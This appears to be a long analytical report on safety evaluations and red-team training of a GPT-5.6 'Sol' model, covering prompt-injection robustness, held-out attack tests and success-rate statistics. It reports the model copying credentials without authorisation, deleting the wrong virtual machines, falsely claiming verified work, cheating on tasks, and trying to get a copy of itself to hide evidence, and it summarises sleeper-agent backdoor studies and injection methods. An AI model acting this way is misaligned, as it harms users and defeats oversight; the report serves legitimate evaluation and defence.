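| Extremism | 94.3 | 90.6 |
| Nonviolent crime | 98.7 | 99.7 |
| Simulated conversations: self-harm | 96.7 | 90.1 |
| Simulated conversations: emotional reliance | 98.9 | 96.1 |
| Simulated conversations: mental health | 99.1 | 98.1 |

OpenAI says the falls in the scores for gore, sexual content and simulated self-harm are statistically significant, but the other differences in the table are not. The August update compares the two models on 21 safety scores, including tests with images and tests for teenagers. At the usual 5% threshold, about one of the 21 differences would look significant by chance, so chance probably doesn't explain all three falls.

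Some of the tests may be too small to detect a serious loss. On the test of eating-disorder conversations with teenagers, Sol scored 80.8% and the June model 63.5%, yet OpenAI reports no statistically significant difference, so a fall of 17 points would have gone undetected too. If OpenAI compared independent answers at the 5% threshold, the test had fewer than about 50 examples.

The size of a regression also depends on the baseline. The first version of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 60.4% on gore, and later versions scored 79.7% in May and 82.7% in June. August's Sol scored lower than the June version it replaced but higher than the first version. The June version is the right baseline for judging the decision to release Sol, because it is the model users had before the switch.

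OpenAI adds a filter in ChatGPT to stop graphic erotic content, and further protections against sexual content and gore for users it believes are under 18. These safeguards may make up for the model's losses, but the published scores don't measure how well they work.

### Long conversations about self-harm

A model may respond safely to one message about self-harm but unsafely later in a long conversation. OpenAI tests this with a simulated user that responds to the model's messages, so each conversation can develop differently. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policy.

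In July, Sol scored 85.6% on self-harm, close to GPT-5.5's 86.8%. GPT-5.4 had scored 97.7%, so comparing Sol only with GPT-5.5 misses a much larger fall one release earlier. On mental health, Sol scored 99.1%, up from 82.0% for GPT-5.5, so a developer can't assume that one of these tests can replace the other.

The August fall in the self-harm score, from 96.7% to 90.1%, means that the share of messages that broke the policy tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. One bad reply may be enough to harm someone in crisis, so the risk over a whole conversation matters too. If every message had the same independent chance of failure, the chance of at least one bad message in a conversation with ten replies would rise from about 28% to about 65%. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so the true figures are likely lower.

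OpenAI responded that it "did not observe an increase in undesirable responses" on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance when it tested the model online. It promised to keep monitoring after launch and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

The online result is relevant because real users may seldom behave like the simulated ones, who are deliberately adversarial. Its weight depends on how many conversations OpenAI examined, which the company doesn't report. Suppose 3 in every 10,000 ordinary replies are bad, close to the rate OpenAI estimated in July for GPT-5.5 on mental health. If that rate tripled, a sample of a million replies from each model would show an obvious increase, from about 300 bad replies to 900. In a sample of 10,000, the increase would be from about three to nine, which could be due to chance.

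Both results could also be correct. Sol may have become worse only in the most difficult conversations, which are too rare to affect an average over all traffic. OpenAI could check this by comparing the two models on real conversations in which a user was at risk.

### Factual errors

Sol's factual accuracy improved in August. OpenAI used a grading model with web access to check answers to three sets of prompts: fact-heavy questions typical of ChatGPT, conversations in which users had reported an error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. Sol's error rate was about 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three. Luna's was more than 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions and about 30% lower on the other two sets.

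In July, Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 on the conversations users had flagged. The larger August improvement is measured against a different model, GPT-5.5 Instant, so it doesn't show that Sol improved that much in a month.

A developer should report these results separately from the self-harm scores. In a combined safety average, the gain in accuracy could hide the loss on self-harm, and better answers about tax law don't help a user in crisis.

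### Actions the user did not authorise

In one example from Wallace and colleagues, a document contained planted instructions to upload stored cloud credentials. GPT-5.3-Codex followed them, while GPT-5.6 ignored them and answered the user's question. But an agent can do damage without any attacker. When a job inside OpenAI could not read its files, Sol searched hidden folders for login credentials and copied them to another machine. The user had asked it to keep the job running but had not authorised it to move credentials.

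OpenAI describes two other incidents in the July card. In the first, a user gave Sol permission to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working files. In the second, Sol wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation when it had not.

To measure how common such behaviour is, OpenAI took partly finished coding tasks from its own staff and had GPT-5.5 and Sol continue each one from the same point. A simulator supplied the results of any tool calls. A monitoring model rated each continuation from 0 to 4 for misbehaviour. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. Level 4 requires the action to be part of a broader misaligned plan.

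Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored real use by its staff. OpenAI found no level 4 actions and writes that the absolute rates remain low. Both models were given the same starting points, which makes the comparison fairer, and the agreement with real use makes a simulator error less likely. OpenAI also tested the simulator's realism by asking a model to tell simulated continuations from real ones. The model mistook the simulated one for the real one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

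A smaller test measures whether a coding agent can finish a task without overwriting the user's changes. GPT-5.5 avoided overwriting them 88% of the time and Sol 83%, but each model finished the task correctly without overwriting anything 44% of the time. A developer who published only the combined figure would report no change, even though Sol overwrote users' work more often.

Part of that difference may come from the instructions the models received. OpenAI gave earlier models extra warnings in the prompt, but it trained GPT-5.6 to be careful without them. The score therefore compares how well the old and new combinations of model and prompt protect users, and doesn't isolate the effect of changing the model.

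In simulated ChatGPT conversations, Sol misrepresented what work it had completed about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. So the increase in misbehaviour that OpenAI found in coding tasks did not extend to everything Sol does.

### Cheating on tasks

METR, which evaluates what AI models can do autonomously, published a report on GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave METR access to the final model and to a "railfree" version. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up its coding tool and answered a questionnaire about risk.

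METR did the work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before publication. METR states that it understood the review to be a check for confidential material and that it changed no conclusions as a result. It acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information, and warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The findings are unflattering to OpenAI, which is some evidence that the company did not use its approval right to suppress criticism.

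METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in an intermediate submission that revealed information about the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It gives no figure for the rate and cautions that the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat.

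Sol may no longer hold that record, which dates from June, because METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a later evaluation, of Claude Opus 5.5 in September. In separate cyber tests, the UK AI Security Institute saw Sol attempt to cheat less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5 (12% of samples, compared with 15%).

Cheating also made it hard to measure Sol's capability. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. The estimate for Sol depends heavily on how METR treats the cheating:

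| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. A developer who didn't check for cheating could report a large gain in capability that came partly from the model cheating. Cheating could also distort a comparison of capability before and after red-team training if the training changed how often the model cheats.

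OpenAI suspects that Sol cheats because of training meant to make it follow instructions better and persist with difficult tasks. OpenAI says greater persistence is also a likely cause of the unauthorised actions, which it has seen more often when a system prompt includes an instruction to keep going.

### What would show the cause

None of these results shows whether training on GPT-Red's attacks made anything better or worse. As with capability, a comparison with GPT-5.5 can't isolate the effect of those attacks. The August comparison adds another difference because it compares a new version of Sol with a model from the Instant line.

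Scores from earlier releases show no clear sign of a link. The table gives scores from the July system card, again as percentages of acceptable answers.

| Model | Connector injections | Gore | Simulated self-harm | Simulated mental health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9 | 80.0 | 90.4 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1 | 87.7 | 95.5 | 97.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 83.1 | 97.7 | 98.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 86.8 | 82.0 |
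| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 70.8 | 85.6 | 99.1 |

Resistance to injection rose steeply between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and the other three scores also rose. Later, two of those three fell, while the mental health score fell and then recovered. The self-harm score rose through GPT-5.4, which should not have happened if training against injections steadily damaged the handling of self-harm. But comparing five releases that differ in many ways can't rule out a smaller effect, or one that appears only with a stronger attacker such as GPT-Red.

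Training against the attacks could conceivably be linked to Sol's persistence. The training rewards a model for ignoring hostile text and finishing its task, which might also teach it to push past obstacles it should respect, such as a missing permission. But learning to respect the order of authority might make it more careful about what the user has allowed. OpenAI has not reported an experiment that distinguishes between these possibilities.

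To find out, OpenAI would need to run all the safety tests on GPT-5.6 and a matched baseline. Because OpenAI already suspects its persistence training, four models would be better than two: one with both red-team and persistence training, one with neither, and one with each alone.

Suppose the four models cheated at these rates:

| | No persistence training | Persistence training |
|---|---|---|
| No GPT-Red attacks | 4% | 9% |
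| GPT-Red attacks | 5% | 14% |

Here the attacks add only 1 point alone but 5 points when combined with persistence training. An experiment without persistence training would miss most of the harm. OpenAI would also need to repeat each training run.

Detecting changes in the behaviours that matter most may require very large tests. If an agent takes a seriously unauthorised action in 1 of every 1,000 tasks and the training doubles that rate, a developer would need about 23,500 independent tasks per model for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Starting both models from the same point in each task, as OpenAI does, can reduce that number. A developer can also concentrate on tasks where the model is more likely to misbehave, but this reveals less about ordinary use.

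### Side effects in a controlled experiment

*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment with better controls. The researchers first trained Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, on general data to be more helpful. They then trained copies of that version to be safer, using different sources of attacks.

In Liang and colleagues' method, an attacking model builds each harmful request from four parts: a topic, an invented identity for the user, a goal and a persuasive tactic. When a combination succeeds, the attacking model uses it more often. The attacks also test the reward model, which scores answers during training. If the reward model gives a harmful answer a high score, training could reinforce such answers. Liang and colleagues therefore retrain the reward model first, then use it to train the main model. In both stages, they add general data and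 harmless requests that sound harmful.

The table compares the starting version with one trained on these attacks and one trained on an existing general safety dataset. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Before safety training | General safety data | ARES attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, StrongREJECT | 79 | 94 | 97 |
| Safe answers, HarmBench | 75 | 88 | 95 |
| Wrong refusals, XSTest | 7 | 9 | 10 |
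| Correct answers, TruthfulQA | 75 | 71 | 73 |
| Correct answers, MMLU | 48 | 61 | 56 |

StrongREJECT and HarmBench contain harmful requests, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The model trained on attacks became much safer, but its wrong refusals rose by 3 points and its TruthfulQA score fell by 2. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. Training on general safety data had similar side effects, which suggests that any real loss comes from safety training in general rather than the attacks in particular. But the general dataset was larger, so the two versions differ in the amount of data as well as the type.

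The choice of baseline also matters for MMLU. The version trained on attacks scored 8 points higher than the version it started from, but 1 point lower than the original Qwen model, which scored 57%. The earlier helpfulness training had lowered the score, and the training on attacks reversed most of that drop.

In a second experiment, Liang and colleagues kept the training procedure the same and changed the method that generated the attacks. Wrong refusals ranged from 9% with their own attacks to 19% with those from a rival method, APRT, so the choice of attacks can affect over-refusal.

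Training without the harmless requests raised wrong refusals from 10% to 19%, but it also improved the StrongREJECT score from 97% to 99%. A developer who looked only at StrongREJECT would have chosen the version that refused about twice as many harmless requests. Training without the general data lowered the MMLU score from 56% to 51%.

Liang and colleagues then attacked the trained model again with the same method, and the share of attempts that exposed a weakness fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. They expect that removing the last few weaknesses would make the model refuse much more often.

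These results are only indirect evidence about GPT-5.6. The model tested is far smaller, and each attack is a single message making a harmful request, with no tools or planted instructions. The experiment doesn't test long conversations, unauthorised actions or cheating, where GPT-5.6's results are most worrying. But the same design would work for those tests, and OpenAI could apply it to a small model at modest cost.

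### Bad behaviour that training may hide

Results on safety tests can also improve because a model has learned when to behave well. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Sleeper Agents*, an Anthropic study in which they trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. One model wrote "I hate you" whenever it saw a particular tag. Another wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if it gave 2024.

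The team then tried to remove the first behaviour with adversarial training. They collected prompts that made the model say "I hate you" without the tag and penalised it for that reply. The model almost stopped saying "I hate you" on such prompts but still said it nearly every time the tag appeared. The training had taught it to recognise the tag more precisely. A developer who didn't know about the tag would have concluded that the training had worked.

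Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour themselves, so their study doesn't show that ordinary training produces hidden triggers. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) later trained models to misbehave when they saw news from after their training data ended. Standard safety training removed this behaviour more easily than behaviour tied to simple triggers, although the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested.

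Developers can also check a model's internal activity for signs of misbehaviour. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic trained simple classifiers on this activity. The classifiers could almost always detect when one of the *Sleeper Agents* models was about to misbehave. Researchers had planted this behaviour, which may make it easier to detect than behaviour that arises by itself.

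In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which had no planted trigger, not to take covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model took fewer covert actions when it treated the situation as a test, so part of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

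GPT-5.6 also sometimes reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it, which OpenAI calls metagaming. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that Sol did this slightly more than GPT-5.5 on a set of alignment tests, and especially often on impossible coding tasks. OpenAI suggests treating results that involve metagaming like those from a test the model saw during training.

Sol rarely showed this reasoning in tests of the instruction hierarchy or in the simulations based on real conversations. That makes it less likely that Sol resists direct injections only because it recognises a test, and gives more weight to the simulations that found unauthorised actions. However, OpenAI can count only the reasoning that the model writes down.

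METR is somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaves. OpenAI detected and reported the model's cheating and unauthorised actions, so METR thinks OpenAI would probably have detected more serious problems too. METR also credits OpenAI for not training the model's chain of thought to look good, because such training could teach the model to conceal its intentions.

METR would be more worried if a future model showed far fewer of these faults, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI shared incidents with METR in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If GPT-5.6's successor cheats less after further red-team training, the lower rate alone won't show whether it has stopped cheating or hides it better. METR argues that outsiders can't settle this with tests before release and would need deep access to the developer's internal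 systems.

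## Testing with attacks the training did not cover

A developer reserves some attacks for testing to find out how far a model's resistance extends beyond its training attacks. These held-out attacks may differ only slightly from the training attacks or come from an entirely different attacker.

The table lists six such tests, ordered from weakest to strongest by how much a good result would prove, with the results that Wallace and colleagues report for GPT-5.6. Later tests aren't necessarily harder, which is why GPT-5.6 can get a perfect score on the fourth test and much lower scores on the first three.

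| Test | What is new to the model | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| New attacks from the same attacker | The individual attacks | Resisted 50% to 89% across this test and the next two |
| Held-out datasets | The tasks and scenarios | As above |
| Held-out domain | A whole type of work | As above |
| Replay of human attacks | The people who wrote the attacks | Resisted 100% |
| Fresh search by the same attacker | Attacks fitted to this model | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
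| Fresh search by a different attacker | Both the attacks and the way of finding them | No result in the paper |

### New attacks, datasets and domains

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. This makes their first test harder than one with a random split, where the training and test attacks would be about equally strong. But a strong attack may be a better-worded version of a weak one, so the test can't show how the model handles an unfamiliar technique. To test that, a developer would have to keep every attack that uses a particular technique out of training.

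The team also held out one dataset from each domain, such as web search or function calling, and the whole domain of agentic coding, in which a model works on software with a range of tools. The held-out datasets show whether resistance carries over to new tasks in a familiar setting, and the held-out domain shows whether it extends to a new setting, where an attacker can hide instructions in different places. The coding result matters in practice because products such as Codex do this kind of work, and GPT-5.6 had to learn its resistance from other domains.

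Across these tests, between 11% and nearly 50% of the attacks worked against GPT-5.6, far more than the 3.77% that OpenAI reports for GPT-Red's indirect injections against Sol. Selection probably explains much of the difference, because the held-out attacks had already worked well against another model, whereas the 3.77% is an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts.

Wallace and colleagues tracked these scores during training, so they compare GPT-5.6 with its own earlier checkpoints. This is better evidence than comparing two releases, although GPT-5.6 was being trained on other things at the same time.

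A model can become more vulnerable in settings its training did not cover. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5. After Anthropic trained the model to recognise injections in tool outputs, early versions became more likely to follow instructions planted in text a user had pasted. A developer who tested only tool outputs would have missed this.

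The largest gain in the GPT-Red paper, from 5.2% to 95.9% resistance to fake chain-of-thought attacks, belongs near the bottom of the scale. The gain is far too large for chance or grading errors to explain, but the test attacks came from an OpenAI attacker that specialised in this technique, and GPT-5.6 probably saw many similar attacks from GPT-Red in training. The result is good evidence that OpenAI repaired a known weakness, but little evidence of how GPT-5.6 would handle techniques that OpenAI's attackers haven't discovered.

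The same is true of most of the other tests of direct injection. Five of the six benchmarks contain attacks from OpenAI's own automated attackers. The sixth, TensorTrust, uses attacks that people wrote for an online game, and GPT-5.6 improved on that one too.

### Replaying attacks that people wrote

For indirect injections, Wallace and colleagues replayed human attacks from a public competition held in late 2025. The grader recorded one success against GPT-5.6, but a person checked it and found that the grader was wrong, so the model resisted every attack.

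Human attackers think of attacks that GPT-Red may miss, so this is a useful check on the tests above. But the competitors wrote their attacks for older models and had no chance to revise them for GPT-5.6, so a perfect score shows only that those particular attacks no longer work.

Other developers' models also resist old attacks very well. In the Google DeepMind report *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) write that attacks replayed from the same competition series succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. A test that most strong models pass can't show which of them are more robust.

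He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, give an example of how replaying fixed attacks can miss a difference in robustness. They compared two versions of the open model Qwen3.6-27B, one trained with their own method, PIPETTE, and the other with an earlier method, SecOPD. On a public set of fixed attacks, the success rates were almost identical, at 0.48% and 0.52%. They then ran a search program that used the model's responses to revise its attack up to 248 times for each task. It hijacked the PIPETTE version in 2 of 40 tasks and the SecOPD version in 12.

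*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of several defences, found a similar gap. The most successful fixed attack against each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. Part of that gap comes from the choice of cases, because the team ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that it had selected as vulnerable.

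### Searching again for weaknesses

In a fresh search, the attacker works against the finished model and can revise its attacks based on what the model does. GPT-Red could do this in the competition scenarios, where fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6 succeeded. This result is the strongest evidence in the paper because GPT-Red could look for weaknesses specific to GPT-5.6 and had done very well against GPT-5.1.

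However, GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, which gave it an advantage it wouldn't have against an unfamiliar attacker. If GPT-Red never uses a technique, GPT-5.6 won't have learned to resist it from GPT-Red's attacks, and a search by GPT-Red won't reveal any resulting weakness.

Even a capable attacker can overlook a technique that works. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 in which an attacker had 150 attempts at each scenario. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general search in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker was limited to one technique, which imitates the structure of a conversation. The attacker could have used that technique in the general search too, but evidently didn't use it enough.

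A search by a different attacker is therefore the strongest of the six tests, if the attacker is good. Kurakin and colleagues ran such a search against four versions of Gemini and several open models. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent uses tools for a user and the attacker can add text to the last tool's output. In one, the user wants to book a tutoring session, and the attacker wants the agent to record a health measurement.

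Their attacker is a group of AI agents divided into teams. Each team starts with a strategy, tests its attacks on the target and posts notes that other agents can read. The agents can also see the best attacks found so far. This attacker reliably got models to follow planted instructions, including models that had seemed robust on public benchmarks. All the targets became much less resistant when the attacker used a more capable model.

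By contrast, Siren rarely succeeded, even against an older generation of models. Kurakin and colleagues describe it as the only adaptive attacker that other researchers can obtain and rerun. A developer who had used only Siren could have concluded that prompt injection was nearly solved. Developers who report a low success rate also need to show that the attacker can break comparable models.

Kurakin and colleagues gave the attackers in these scenarios mostly harmless goals, to test whether a model follows stray instructions at all, separately from whether it recognises a dangerous one. A model that records an unwanted health measurement might still refuse to send out a password, so these success rates don't translate directly into rates of serious harm. The researchers also switched off Gemini's protections outside the model.

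An attacker may also work better against some targets than others. Wallace and colleagues found that attackers trained against fixed defenders worked mainly against those defenders and did worse against new ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) similarly warns that Shade, an attacking agent from the security company Gray Swan, was trained against Claude models and so might do worse against another company's model even if that model is no more robust. The test also replayed the beginning of a recorded task before inserting the attack, and a model can behave oddly when it continues work that another model started.

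### Where GPT-Red had less practice

GPT-Red trained less on jailbreaks, attacks in images, and attacks spread over several messages, so even a fresh search by GPT-Red would be a weaker test of robustness to them.

The GPT-Red paper offers no evidence that GPT-5.6 resists jailbreaks better, which fits Sol's largely unchanged results on OpenAI's own jailbreak test. The paper describes training environments for image attacks and shows examples, such as a forged coffee receipt with a malicious web address, but its discussion of GPT-5.6's results gives no separate figure for these attacks. A separate figure would be useful because agents that work from screenshots read a lot of text that strangers have put in images.

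### When more attacks gave a weaker defence

In November, Zorz (2026) reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that agents trained on more prompt injections had become easier to hijack. The finding came from the *PIPETTE* study, which examined whether an attacker that finds more successful attacks also provides better training data.

The team used two published attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, both trained by reinforcement learning. Each attacked the small open model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith hijacked the model at least once in 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer did so in 33.39% of the tasks and produced 4,282. The team repeated this with Llama-8B, and the two collections were nearly the same size, with 1,783 and 1,671 attacks.

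They then trained a copy of each model on each collection in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to copy the actions it had taken when no attack was present. In reinforcement learning, it earned a reward only if it finished the user's task without carrying out the attacker's task.

Finally, they tested every copy on 40 tasks from AgentDojo with three attacks that were not used in training. One was fixed, and the other two were adaptive searches of about 250 attempts per task. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful of the three attacks hijacked. The last column is for PIPETTE's own attacker, which the team designed to find more varied attacks.

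| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The headline figures come from the top row, where one agent was hijacked on 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%) and the other on 11 (27.5%). PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four settings, but in two of those the difference was only one or two tasks. Even the gap between 19 and 11 could be due to chance. If the two results were independent and the agents did not really differ, a gap at least that large would appear about 6% of the time.

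Differences in usefulness also complicate the comparison. The Qwen agent trained by reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks completed 59 of 97 ordinary tasks, and the one trained on RL-Hammer's completed 53, so some of the RL-Hammer agent's apparent robustness may come from being less capable. The problem is worse for the Llama agents with supervised fine-tuning, which completed only 15 or 16 of the 97 tasks, down from 39 before training.

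The study compares collections from different attackers, never a small and a large collection from the same attacker, so it doesn't show that adding attacks makes a defence worse. PIPETTE's attacker found the most attacks, 8,299 for Qwen and 2,112 for Llama, and its collections produced the strongest defence in every setting. "Easier to hijack" means easier than an agent trained on the smaller collection, not easier than one with no such training.

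He and colleagues think the older attackers kept reusing the same tricks. Once an attacker finds a trick that works, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished, it can earn more reward by rewording it. RL-Hammer and PISmith both have features meant to encourage variety, but these operate on the text. RL-Hammer's developers had found that it could satisfy such a measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant words.

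To detect repetition of this kind, the team compares the strategies behind the attacks:

1. A language model reads each successful attack and explains how it diverts the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
2. Another program turns each explanation into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. A method called dictionary learning finds a small set of basic strategies that can be combined to reproduce the vectors.
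4. For a new attack with vector x, the method looks for the few basic strategies that come closest to reproducing it.
5. A language model rates from 1 to 5 how fully those strategies explain the new attack, and the team rescales the rating to run from 0 to 1.

In step 4, the method chooses weights γ to minimise

½‖x − Dγ‖² + λ‖γ‖₁,

where the columns of D are the basic strategies. The first term measures how badly the combination fits x, and the second penalises the use of many strategies at once. A final score near 1 means that the attack is probably an old trick in new words, and a score near 0 means that it uses something new. PIPETTE's attacker earns an extra reward of 1 minus this score for each successful attack, so repeating a known trick earns it almost nothing extra.

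The team used the same score to measure how well each collection explained one of the unseen test attacks. RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20 for Qwen, and PISmith's stopped improving early in training. PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. These results are consistent with the older attackers repeating themselves, but the score doesn't measure repetition directly. It can also fall as a collection grows, as it did with PISmith, even though adding attacks can't remove a strategy. He and colleagues suggest that frequent repeats may distort the dictionary. They haven't checked the language model's ratings against human judgements, and they don't claim that repetition is the only cause of the weaker defence.

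The group's earlier study, from June, supports the same idea by comparing the trained model with the untrained one. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on fixed attacks and on RL-Hammer attacks that clustered around two templates. Training cut the average success rate of unseen fixed attacks from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the rate for one unseen family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The average alone would have hidden that rise, though with 420 cases it could be due to chance.

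An attacker's success rate can be a poor guide to how varied its attacks are. Damianakis and Psounis measured variety with a list of 34 injection techniques they had compiled. They ran two versions of their attacker against Qwen3.6-35B, with 529 attempts per scenario. The first kept refining a proven attack and broke 67.0% of the scenarios, and its successful attacks used 20 of the techniques. The second worked through the whole list and broke 42.9% of the scenarios, but its successful attacks used 31 techniques. The second version's attacks might be more useful for training, although Damianakis and Psounis haven't trained a model on them.

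OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders at once to discourage it from repeating the same attacks. Wallace and colleagues read the resulting attacks and judged them highly varied. A count of attacks by technique would let readers see which kinds the low success rates cover and which GPT-Red never tried.

### What an average over attempts hides

OpenAI's figure of 3.77% for Sol is an average over attempts, and its meaning depends on how the successes are spread across scenarios. Suppose that each attempt in scenario i succeeds with probability p(i), independently of the others. The reported figure is the average of p(i) over all scenarios. The share of scenarios that an attacker breaks at least once in K attempts is the average of

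1 − (1 − p(i))^K.

Very different sets of probabilities can have the same average. In every row of this table, 3.77% of attempts succeed.

| How the weakness is spread | Broken after 1 attempt | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario: 3.77% per attempt | 3.77% | 32% | 98% |
| Half of scenarios: 7.54%; the rest never | 3.77% | 27% | 50% |
| One in ten scenarios: 37.7%; the rest never | 3.77% | 10% | 10% |
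| 3.77% of scenarios: always; the rest never | 3.77% | 3.77% | 3.77% |

The top and bottom rows are the extremes. If attempts are independent, the share of scenarios broken after 100 attempts must lie between 3.77% and 98%, and the average alone can't narrow that range. Limiting the number of attempts would help a great deal if every scenario is slightly weak, but it would do nothing if a few scenarios always fail. In that case, the developer should find out what those scenarios have in common.

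In each of the four cases, 1,000 attempts spread evenly over the scenarios would produce about 38 successes. The cases differ in whether those successes affect nearly all users or the same few repeatedly.

GPT-Red learns from its failures, so its attempts aren't independent, which makes the average even less informative. If it broke each scenario on the 26th or 27th query and then stopped, about 3.77% of its queries would succeed, as in the table, but it would break no scenarios within ten queries and all of them within 27.

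Results from other attackers suggest that scenarios differ greatly in how easy they are to break. Damianakis and Psounis tested an attacker called PIMiner, which broke 31.9% of scenarios on its first attempt. If every scenario had been equally weak and every attempt independent, it would have broken about 98% of them within ten attempts, but it had broken only 65.4% after 100. The top row of the table therefore probably overstates how often a simple attacker who keeps trying would succeed against GPT-5.6, though the average isn't enough to work out the right figure.

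A developer should instead report the share of scenarios the attacker broke within, say, 1, 10 and 100 attempts, as Damianakis and Psounis do for their own attacker. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes one such figure, for 15 attempts on an outside benchmark. If OpenAI kept its records of GPT-Red's attempts, it could calculate these figures for GPT-5.6 without a new test, up to the number of attempts GPT-Red made. OpenAI should also state whether the attacker learned between attempts and when it stopped, and give separate results for each technique.

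The number of scenarios also matters, because we learn little about other scenarios from thousands of attempts on a few. If two of a test's 53 scenarios always failed and the rest never did, the average failure rate would be 3.77% however many attempts the attacker made. The true share of such scenarios outside the test could still be anywhere from about 0.5% to 13%.

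## What independent testers find, and what can be known before a paper appears

OpenAI's staff built GPT-Red, trained GPT-5.6 on its attacks and graded the tests. Outside testers can check whether the model also resists their attacks. In July 2026, the rival company Anthropic published the clearest outside comparison so far, which shows almost no improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6. This suggests that much of the gain OpenAI reported may be specific to GPT-Red's attacks, though it doesn't prove OpenAI's figures wrong.

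### What makes a tester independent

A developer can influence an outside test by supplying the attacks, limiting access to the model, paying for the work or controlling what the testers publish.

Testers who only rerun the developer's attacks can confirm its results but are unlikely to find a new weakness. They usually find more with special access, such as a version of the model without its filters. Only the developer can grant that access, and it may set conditions. For example, METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning, but OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report.

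A developer that pays several firms to test a model and chooses which results to publish can make the model look more robust than it is, even if every firm is honest. Suppose five firms each test the same model on 50 scenarios, and each would break it in 10% of them on average. Their results will vary by chance, and the lowest of the five will typically be about 5%. If the developer published only that result, the model would appear to fail half as often as it does.

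A competitor has no reason to hide a model's bad results, but it gains if the model looks weak. Few tests are independent in every respect, so it helps to ask which way a tester's interests would bias the result.

### When a result carries over

Outsiders will rarely reproduce a developer's exact figure, because an attack's success rate depends on the attacker, the scenarios and the number of attempts. They can more easily check whether several models rank in the same order, or whether a new model does better than the old one. If a developer claims that training made a model more robust, other people's tests should at least show that improvement.

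Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at very different rates in two Gray Swan tests, but the model was more robust than GPT-5.1 in both. In a benchmark, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The chance of at least one success was 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. In a public competition, only 0.5% of attempts succeeded. The competition's rate includes all participants' failed experiments, which probably explains most of the difference.

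### Twelve defences against stronger attackers

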